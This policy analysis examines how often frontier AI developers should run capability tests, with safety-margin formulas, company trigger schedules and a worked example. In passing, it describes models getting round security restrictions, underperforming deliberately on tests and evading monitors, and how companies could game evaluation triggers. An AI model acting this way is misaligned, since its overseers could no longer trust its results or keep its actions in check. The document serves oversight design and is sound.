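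Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later. The latest public assessment can therefore be about seven months old just before a new report appears.

Anthropic chose long intervals because it found that its original three-month schedule forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive tests and better methods. One round in 2024 still finished three days late. This is a strong argument against full assessments every three months but a weak one against automated tests.

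External review adds more delay. The policy calls for reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, but requires external review only in certain cases. The August report appeared on the 14th. A fairly light review of one section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), followed 67 days later, and a review of the section on automated research came 83 days after the report. Until such reviews appear, readers depend on the company's account. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the new reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

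The policy may soon change again. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is considering an update meant to preserve human control over frontier model development.

### Deriving the safety margin

A reassuring test result has to remain true until the next test and then for as long as the developer needs to respond. The alert threshold must be far enough below the dangerous level to cover that whole period. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, tests that underestimate the model's capabilities, and safeguards that fail. The Code gives no formula for this margin, but a developer can derive one if it measures capability on a scale with a known growth rate.

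Let D be the dangerous level, A the alert threshold, I the interval between tests and d the time in which capability doubles. In the worst case, a model scores just below A on the day of a test. By the next test, capability has grown by a factor of 2^(I/d), and the result must not exceed D. So

A = D / 2^(I/d)

METR's time horizon can serve as the scale. It measures how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose a developer considers a horizon of eight hours dangerous and tests every six months, or 182.5 days. (The eight-hour level is only an illustration, since METR measured longer horizons for the best models in 2026.) If the horizon doubles every 207 days, it grows by a factor of 2^0.88, or 1.84, between tests, so the alert threshold has to be near 4.3 hours. If it doubles every four months, the factor is 2.83 and the threshold falls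 to about 2.8 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, the factor is 4.14 and the threshold is about 1.9 hours.

These figures cover only growth between tests. After an alert, the developer still has to run stronger tests and install safeguards, and its next models may go on improving while it does so. Call this response time R. The test may also understate the model by some factor e. The full formula is

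A = D / (2^((I + R)/d) × e)

The table adds a response time of three months and then assumes that the true horizon could be 1.5 times the measured one.

| Doubling time | Alert for growth between tests | With three months to respond | With measurement error as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 4.3 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 89 days | 1.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 0.6 hours |

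At the fastest rate, the alert threshold is less than a tenth of the dangerous level. Reaching it only means that a closer test is due, so it is useful even if every serious model exceeds it. If the closer tests are too much work, the developer can shorten one of the times in the formula.

Testing every three months instead of every six would roughly double the permissible alert in the last row, whichever column applies. Testing more often than that brings smaller gains because the developer still needs time to respond. With three months to respond and a doubling time of 89 days, even continuous testing would require an alert at or below 3.9 hours, before any allowance for error. A higher alert is permissible only if the developer prepares its safeguards in advance or stops improving its models while it installs them. A pause in training can therefore replace part of the margin, provided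 the developer does pause when the alert comes.

Measurement error needs a separate allowance because testing more often doesn't remove it. A scaffold that understates a model's capability by a third today will probably still do so next week.

### Choosing a growth rate

The three doubling times come from different periods. The 207 days, or about seven months, is close to METR's trend for frontier models since 2019. AISI and Anthropic have estimated about four months from more recent models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so 89 days may be slightly too short. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. That is about a threefold rise in seven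 months, or a doubling time of about 4.4 months.

All these trends compare successive frontier models, so they don't measure how a single released model improves as people find better ways to use it. That improvement may be slower on average and come in jumps, and the time-horizon trend can't be used to estimate it. A developer therefore needs separate margins for its next models and for models already on the market. It can base the first on the frontier trend. For the second, it could rerun old evaluations with new scaffolds and record how far the scores rise in six months.

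The scale also has an upper limit, since METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that reaches this limit has passed an alert set at two or four hours, but the test can't measure how much of the margin is left. The developer would then need longer tasks or another measure. A horizon measured mostly on software tasks is also a poor guide to other dangers, such as biological weapons.

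The growth rate can change between tests. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If growth in the time horizon sped up by the same factor, a margin designed to last six months would last about 96 days, or between 65 and 122 days across the interval. The index and the time horizon may not move together, so the calculation only illustrates the risk of assuming that an old trend will continue.

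Measure 1.1 of the Code already requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. It would make sense to use the same growth rate for that forecast and for the margin. If a company assumed faster progress in one than in the other, the AI Office could ask why.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

People who plan equipment inspections face a similar problem, because a fault can occur at any time but they find it only when they look. If a change is equally likely on any day between tests, the next test comes half an interval later on average. Each test that misses the change adds a full interval. If a test detects the change with probability q, and the misses are independent, then

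average delay = I × (1/q − 1/2)

A test that is run every six months and detects 80% of dangerous changes takes 4.5 months on average to find one. A perfect test at that interval takes three months, while a monthly test that detects only half of them takes 1.5 months. The best argument for light tests is that running them more often can more than make up for their lower accuracy. This argument fails if the test misses the change for the same reason every month, because then the delay has no limit.

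A change in the pace of progress is harder to detect than a new skill. Suppose a company's models normally gain one point a month on an index, each measurement has a random error of two points (one standard deviation), and the pace then doubles. After a month, the expected score is only one point above the old trend, which is hard to distinguish from noise. If the company raises an alarm at four points above the trend, it will wait about four months, with a false alarm in about 2% of measurements. An alarm at two points would halve the wait but increase false alarms to about 16%. Factories often add up successive deviations instead, which detects a run of small ones sooner than checking each score separately.

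Anthropic had this difficulty in 2026. Under its policy, it can meet the threshold for automated research if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the company's later statements through the filings for its stock-market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

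METR had meanwhile spent about 11 weeks examining internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Zinner writes that METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds METR's criticism that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

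Researchers still disagree about the size of the effect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's wider range for the acceleration as about 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to settle whether a company has passed a threshold of two. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who thought the threshold had already been crossed.

Anthropic wrote that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind the new model is finished. Anthropic allows the threshold to be met on expectation, so it can act before the benchmarks confirm the trend, but this leaves outsiders with less to check. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. Zinner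 notes that the missing material includes forecasts for future models.

### Events that call for a test

A calendar can leave a sudden change unexamined for months, so a developer also needs triggers tied to events. The tests below are suggestions.

| Event | What may have changed | Possible light test |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident or near miss | The model's tendencies, or how well monitoring works | Recreate the situation in a sealed copy of the environment, many times |
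| A published jailbreak | The strength of refusals and filters | Try the jailbreak, and variations on it, with a fixed set of harmful requests |
| A new fine-tuning service | Both refusals and skills | Fine-tune a copy through the service and repeat the tests for each danger |
| A rival's finding about its own model | The belief that models of this kind can't or won't do something | Repeat the rival's test on the company's own models |

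Apart from the fine-tuning service, these events come from outside or without warning, so the developer needs someone to watch for them and a deadline that starts when that person learns of one. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents (Samwald et al.) could serve as a model. A company has two days to report after it becomes aware of its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The initial report must state what the company has done or intends to do in response, and a light test finished by then would help it decide.

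A rival's finding can be a trigger for evaluation, though a company can easily ignore it because its own model has not changed. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The Code supports this kind of trigger, since Measure 7.6 counts incidents that involve "a similar model".

Several of Anthropic's risk assessments changed or were challenged after publication. Its February 2026 Risk Report called the risk from automated research very low. METR judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, and in May METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. According to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk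 Report* (2026), Anthropic also changed an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one, after disclosing a gap in its filters that it had overlooked for 11 months. This was probably the period in which contractors used its models without those filters.

None of these changes seems to have come from repeating a capability test on an unchanged model. METR questioned the reasoning, and the filter gap was a fault in the safeguards. Clear cases of a scheduled retest changing the conclusion about a released model are hard to find, perhaps because developers rarely publish such retests and usually turn to a newer model within months. The filter gap suggests adding an easy weekly check to any testing schedule. A script could send a harmless test request, which the filters are supposed to block, through every access route to the model, including those for contractors, and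 alert someone if an answer comes back.

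## Choosing and combining triggers

Each kind of trigger responds to some changes in a model or its use and misses others, so a developer has to either combine several kinds or choose which gaps it can accept.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | Cost | Outside checking | Gaming | Catches early | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Very low | Easy for raw compute, hard for effective | Hard for raw, easier for effective | Growth during a long first run | Gains that need little compute |
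| Development stage | Weeks ahead | Low | Fairly easy, from training logs | Fairly easy | Gains from post-training | Changes within a phase or after training |
| Access and tools | Before the change | Moderate | Easy if access records are accurate | Fairly easy | Harm from new users or permissions | A stronger model with the same access |
| Inference compute | Before its own changes, after other people's | High | Easy for public limits, hard for internal ones | Fairly easy | Sudden gains in an unchanged model | Scaffolds that do more with fewer tokens |
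| Measured capability | Only after a test | Low if benchmarks already run | Hard | Easy | Unexpected gains, whatever the cause | Skills the benchmark doesn't cover |
| Elapsed time | Years ahead | Low | Very easy | Hard | Slow change after release | Sudden change between dates |
| Events | When they happen | Low until one happens | Easy if public, hard if internal | Easy | New jailbreaks and incidents | Anything nobody has noticed |

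An early signal gives the developer time to prepare. The developer can calculate compute doublings before training starts and book evaluators for them. It may learn of an access change only when someone requests it, which leaves little time to book evaluators but still allows the developer to refuse the change. Capability and event triggers give no notice.

Tracking compute, development phases and dates costs almost nothing, so nearly all the expense comes from the tests. Access triggers cost more because a new tool may need a test designed for it. Inference triggers are the most expensive per test, since a test that uses ten times the tokens costs about ten times as much. Event triggers cost little in a year with few events, but the tests that follow an event are urgent and interrupt other work.

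Dates are the easiest trigger for an outsider to check, since the AI Office needs only a dated test record. Raw compute is almost as easy to check, using chip records. Development phases and user permissions leave logs that an inspector can read if the company cooperates. A low capability score is hard to verify because it may reflect weak elicitation.

A company that wanted fewer tests could get around a carelessly worded rule without breaking it by calling six months of reinforcement learning a single phase, adding people to a team that already has access, or leaving re-read text out of its token count. With a capability trigger, it could test the model with a poor scaffold, which is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. It can also weaken an event trigger by being slow to call something an incident. It can't move a scheduled test date, but it can choose which checkpoint to test that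 day, and might pick one just before a much stronger version is ready.

Only a compute trigger is certain to prompt a test in the middle of a long first training run, when the model's users, tools and training phase all stay the same. Event triggers catch sudden changes that people notice, and scheduled tests catch slow changes that go unnoticed.

### Two published schedules

METR's example framework, in the version of 18 November 2025, has the developer run light tests during development:

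- at each doubling of effective compute;
- after each post-training phase;
- before new teams get access to the model;
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities;
- before the developer uses the model to run significant internal operations;
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

At each point, the developer determines which risk tier the model has reached and adjusts its safeguards. If the light tests show a material change in capabilities, the developer then does a full assessment. A full assessment is also due before release, after other material changes, and every six months for the most capable models on the market, subject to the Code's exceptions.

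The list covers training compute, stages, access, tools and capability, but not time or inference compute. It also applies only "during development", so a developer that followed it would have no scheduled light tests between full assessments after release, even though users' scaffolds keep improving. METR joins the items with "and/or", so a company could copy the sentence and later claim that any one of them was enough. METR doesn't recommend the framework as best practice, because it doesn't believe the framework is state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

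Where the Code requires a justification, METR's template has a placeholder: "[Add justification for chosen trigger points.]" This makes sense because the reasons depend on the developer's own measurements. A company could write: "In our last three models, the hacking score never rose by more than 6 points per doubling of effective compute. Our alert threshold is 15 points below the dangerous level. A model just under the threshold would need at least two and a half doublings to become dangerous, and we would test it twice on the way." An inspector could check each of these numbers and ask what happens if the next model improves faster.

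The example framework also quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later develops from that run. A company therefore can't restart its schedule by giving a fine-tuned version a new name.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the framework the company must write under the Code. One short paragraph covers light tests. OpenAI "may from time to time" run them at appropriate trigger points, which "may include" the release of an updated model and times when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed. The tests would help it decide whether it needs more safeguards or an updated Model Report.

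OpenAI explains what the tests are for, but not why it chose these two points. The second is as circular as a capability trigger, unless monitoring or incident reports reveal the change first. Neither point falls clearly within training. The full version that the AI Office receives may contain more triggers and OpenAI's reasons for choosing these two. In practice, OpenAI also went well beyond this paragraph in 2026, when it evaluated Astra during development.

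OpenAI promises to determine every six months whether an update is needed, and considers it unnecessary if capabilities "have not materially changed". This is looser than the Code's rule, which makes an exception for unchanged models only if their tendencies and affordances, as well as their capabilities, are unchanged. A model that gained a browser but no new skills would not qualify for the Code's exception, but might not need an update under OpenAI's rule. OpenAI reduces this difference by also promising an update if new integrations materially increase the risk.

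Among the other signatories, Microsoft had one of the clearest schedules in METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies. It runs a set of benchmarks, called a leading indicator assessment, during pre-training, after pre-training, before deployment and at least every six months. A model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment. Amazon promised to evaluate its models during training, before release and before any major update that could meaningfully improve a released model. The quoted text from both companies includes no trigger for wider internal access.

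### How reviewers graded evaluation frequency

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria, including evaluation frequency. A policy fully meets the frequency criterion if the company regularly repeats its evaluations with maximal elicitation, sets the interval in both time and effective compute, and gives clear reasons for its choice. The table shows the paper's scores beside the timing commitments that METR recorded.

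| Developer | Commitment on timing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | 100% |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | 90% |
| Microsoft | During and after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months | 75% |
| G42 | Throughout the model's life, starting with benchmarks | 50% |
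| Magic | When a model scores above 50% on the coding test LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | At the first external release, then for versions with meaningful new capabilities | 10% |
| Amazon | During training, before release and before major updates | 0% |
| Meta | On a first checkpoint, with more tests if it performs well enough | 0% |
| OpenAI | Before releases and significant changes in deployment conditions | 0% |
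| Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI | None recorded | 0% |

METR counted nine policies that address the timing of evaluations, but Stelling and colleagues gave three of them 0% for evaluation frequency. METR recorded only whether a policy covered timing, while Stelling and colleagues looked for evaluations at regular intervals and gave lower marks for language such as "may". The frequency score also has little to do with a policy's overall grade. OpenAI came second of the 12 overall, with 33%, while Naver came second to last, with 10%. Evaluation frequency makes up only about 1.25% of the total under the published weights.

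The zero scores matter less for choosing trigger points under the Code than they seem to. The criterion gives credit only for intervals in time and compute, so a company could have excellent triggers for access and tools and still score zero. OpenAI's policy covered significant changes such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights, which is a useful access trigger. The criterion also concerns evaluations with maximal elicitation, which the Code does not require for light tests.

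Stelling and colleagues acknowledge wider limits. They graded written commitments and didn't check whether companies kept them or whether the promised tests were any good. A company could earn full marks for promising to run a useless test twice a year. Scoring involved judgement, although two other researchers reviewed every score. The study was done at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its policy. The 100% score was for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

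The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares developers' monitoring practices, found no public safety framework for at least two of them.

### A worked schedule

Suppose a company starts training a new model on 4 January 2027. Its last fully assessed model had an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. The new model's effective compute grows by 5 × 10^24 FLOP a day for 120 days, so it reaches twice the last model's total on 13 February and four times that total on 25 March. The first training run ends on 4 May. The company then trains the model to use tools until 14 June, and runs a long phase of reinforcement learning from 28 June to 30 August. It releases the model on 1 November.

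The company took its dangerous level for hacking from an earlier, August 2025 draft of METR's framework. A model reaches that level if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A light test can't measure this directly, so the company applies the two-line escalation rule described earlier to a shorter test, with lines at 34% and 45%. It has set similar lines for the other dangers.

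During reinforcement learning, the company also runs general benchmarks every Monday and a complete light test at least every four weeks.

| Date | Trigger | Light test | Result that forces a full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February and 25 March 2027 | Effective compute doubles | Questions on biology and hacking, plus simple tasks for a briefly fine-tuned copy | A score above the upper line for either danger |
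| 4 May | The first run ends | The same, with more fine-tuning | A score above the upper line, or a forecast that post-training will take it there |
| 14 June | Tool training ends | Short tests for every danger, with tools and without refusals | A score above an upper line, or a stronger test that can't rule out the danger |
| 21 June | 600 staff are about to get access | 200 typical staff tasks at their real length | The model gets round a security restriction |
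| 26 July | Four weeks of reinforcement learning | The tests of 14 June, plus a check of how well monitors catch bad behaviour | As on 14 June, or monitors that miss severe cases |
| 9 August | The coding benchmark has risen 12 points in two weeks | New hacking tasks with ten times the tokens, and the other danger tests | The model solves a task that needs skills close to the dangerous level |
| 30 August | Reinforcement learning ends | The tests of 14 June | As on 14 June, or signs of deliberate underperformance |
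| 13 September | Staff want to give the model internet access and let it run code without approval | 20 runs of a task with no permitted solution, in a simulated network | A severely harmful action in any run |
| 31 January and 31 July 2028 | Three months since release or since the last full assessment | All danger tests with the best current scaffold, and a check of the filters | A score above an upper line, or 10 points above the last full assessment |
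| 13 March 2028 | The token limit per task is about to rise from 10 million to 100 million | Hacking tasks with 100 million tokens | A score above the upper line |
| 12 June 2028 | Someone publishes a general jailbreak | 200 harmful requests, with variations on the jailbreak | It works for weapons requests, because the case for release assumed that no such jailbreak existed |

The company also carries out three full assessments regardless of what the light tests find. The first begins on 27 September 2027, before release. The other two support the updated Model Reports due on 1 May and 1 November 2028, because this remains the company's most capable public model.

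The results that would force the company to act change as the model develops. In February, only a high score is informative. By September, the company is testing the model's behaviour, and one severe action is enough to force a response. Twenty runs without a severe action would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the company should keep monitoring the model closely after it gets internet access.

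The 13 March test comes before the new limit takes effect. If the model scores above the upper line, the company can keep the old limit until it finishes the full assessment.

#### Removing one kind of trigger at a time

Each row below removes one kind of trigger and keeps the others, including the three full assessments. The changes are invented examples of the kind of problem each trigger is meant to catch.

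| Removed | What changes | Found with the complete schedule | Found without this trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | By 20 March 2027, the model has learned dangerous biology from unfiltered data | 25 March | 4 May, after the first run |
| Stages | Hacking skill jumps in the last month of the first run | 4 May | 21 June |
| Access and tools | The model gets round restrictions if it can reach the internet | 13 September, in a simulation | From 27 September, or in real use |
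| Inference compute | Ten times the tokens lift the hacking score from 41% to 52% | 13 March 2028, before users get them | By 1 May, up to seven weeks after users get them |
| Measured capability | New training tasks improve hacking in early August 2027 | 9 August | 23 August |
| Elapsed time | On 10 July 2028, users publish a much better scaffold | 31 July | By 1 November |
| Events | The jailbreak of 12 June 2028 works | Within a day or two | 31 July, if that test includes it |

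Removing the calendar trigger causes the longest delay, about three months, but removing access triggers may do the most harm. Access triggers let the company find the problem before the model can reach the internet. Without them, 600 staff might each run five sessions a day for the ten working days until the full assessment begins, or 30,000 sessions in total. If the model got round a restriction in one session out of 1,000, there would be 30 incidents on real systems.

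In the compute row, the 40-day delay covers the last third of the first run. On 25 March, the company can still remove the dangerous material from the remaining data and protect the checkpoints better, but by 4 May the finished model has already learned the material.

Removing the stage triggers shows how much the different kinds of trigger overlap. The longest gap between tests before release grows from 41 days to 88, running from 25 March to 21 June. It would be longer still if staff didn't need access that month. The capability trigger brings testing forward by only two weeks here, because a test under the four-week rule would soon detect the same change. It would matter more to a company that tests less often.

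The overlap between the event and elapsed-time triggers is useful because if one fails, the other covers part of the gap. If the company removed both, it might not test against the June jailbreak until the assessment due on 1 November, 142 days later.

A small company could probably manage with three triggers: the end of each training phase, any change in access or tools, and a fixed date every three months. It could count a higher token limit as a change in access, so that the access trigger also covers inference compute. With these triggers, the company in this example would miss the biology problem for 40 days and the jailbreak for seven weeks. The compute trigger is the easiest to drop if the company mostly fine-tunes other companies' models and has no long initial training run.

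### When one test can serve two triggers

The schedule contains 13 light tests. If each takes two people two days, together they take 52 person-days. Three full assessments, each with ten people working for 20 days, would take 600. The light tests would then account for about 8% of total staff time. The computing costs of most short automated tests are also small.

False alarms could add a good deal of work. If every light test covered four dangers, with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the company should expect between two and three false alarms. If each one led to a stronger test that took two people a week, or ten working days, the false alarms would add about half as much work as the light tests themselves. This is a reason to leave out tests that can't give the company new information.

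The Code's safety chapter makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risks at the relevant points in a model's life, so the February test can be much shorter than the August one. According to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), an increase in hacking ability raises the risk of cyberattacks but doesn't significantly change the risk that the model will help someone produce dangerous biological agents. This supports limiting the follow-up to hacking, unless the same improvement could also help someone produce such agents.

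One test can serve two triggers under four conditions:

- both triggers concern the same model version;
- the model had at least the same tools and inference compute in the test as it will have in use;
- the test addresses the danger that each trigger is meant to catch;
- nothing relevant has happened since, such as a new jailbreak or a better scaffold.

The tests of 14 and 21 June partly meet these conditions. The model is the same, so the company can reuse the danger scores from the first test. But those scores don't show whether the model follows instructions during long office tasks, so the second test has to measure that.

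The test on 9 August covers every danger, so it also moves the next four-weekly test from 23 August to 6 September. The phase will have ended by then, and the end-of-phase test on 30 August makes the September test unnecessary. If the company had tested only for hacking on 9 August, tests for the other dangers would still be due on 23 August.

Two triggers on the same day may still need separate tests. Suppose a model finished refusal training on 13 September, the same day staff wanted to give it internet access. They would need both a set of harmful requests to test its refusals and the simulated network to test its behaviour online.

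Results also lose value with age. OpenAI treats any single attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. A developer can reuse a week-old score when the model reaches a second trigger, but after three months it should assume that outsiders have found better elicitation methods, and should rerun the test.

### When a developer may skip a trigger

Some triggers will occur when a test makes little sense. If compute doubles two days before the first run ends, one test at the end is enough, as long as nobody gets new access in between. A release that only corrects the layout of a chat window may count as an "updated model" under OpenAI's wording, but it doesn't need a weapons test.

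Comparison with another company's model is a more doubtful reason. According to METR's excerpts, G42 presumes its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on the relevant open-source benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitively below that threshold. This saves a small developer a lot of work. The presumption fails if G42's model has had special training that the benchmarks don't cover, or if the outside evaluators used weak elicitation. It is safest when the outside model is much stronger and both companies used similar scaffolds.

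A developer should never need to skip an access trigger, because the developer controls when access begins and can make new users wait if the test isn't ready.

For other triggers, a written record should be enough for an inspector to reconstruct the decision. It should name the trigger, the earlier result the developer relied on, everything that has changed since, and the date of the next test. Someone outside the training team should approve it before the test is due. "No change expected" is a poor reason because the test exists to check that expectation. A lack of staff is a reason to postpone the next training phase instead.

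The company should also limit how often it skips tests. It could forbid two skips in a row for the same kind of trigger and report the total number of skips to the AI Office each year. If it skipped six of the 13 tests in the worked schedule, the AI Office would have to judge it by the seven it ran.
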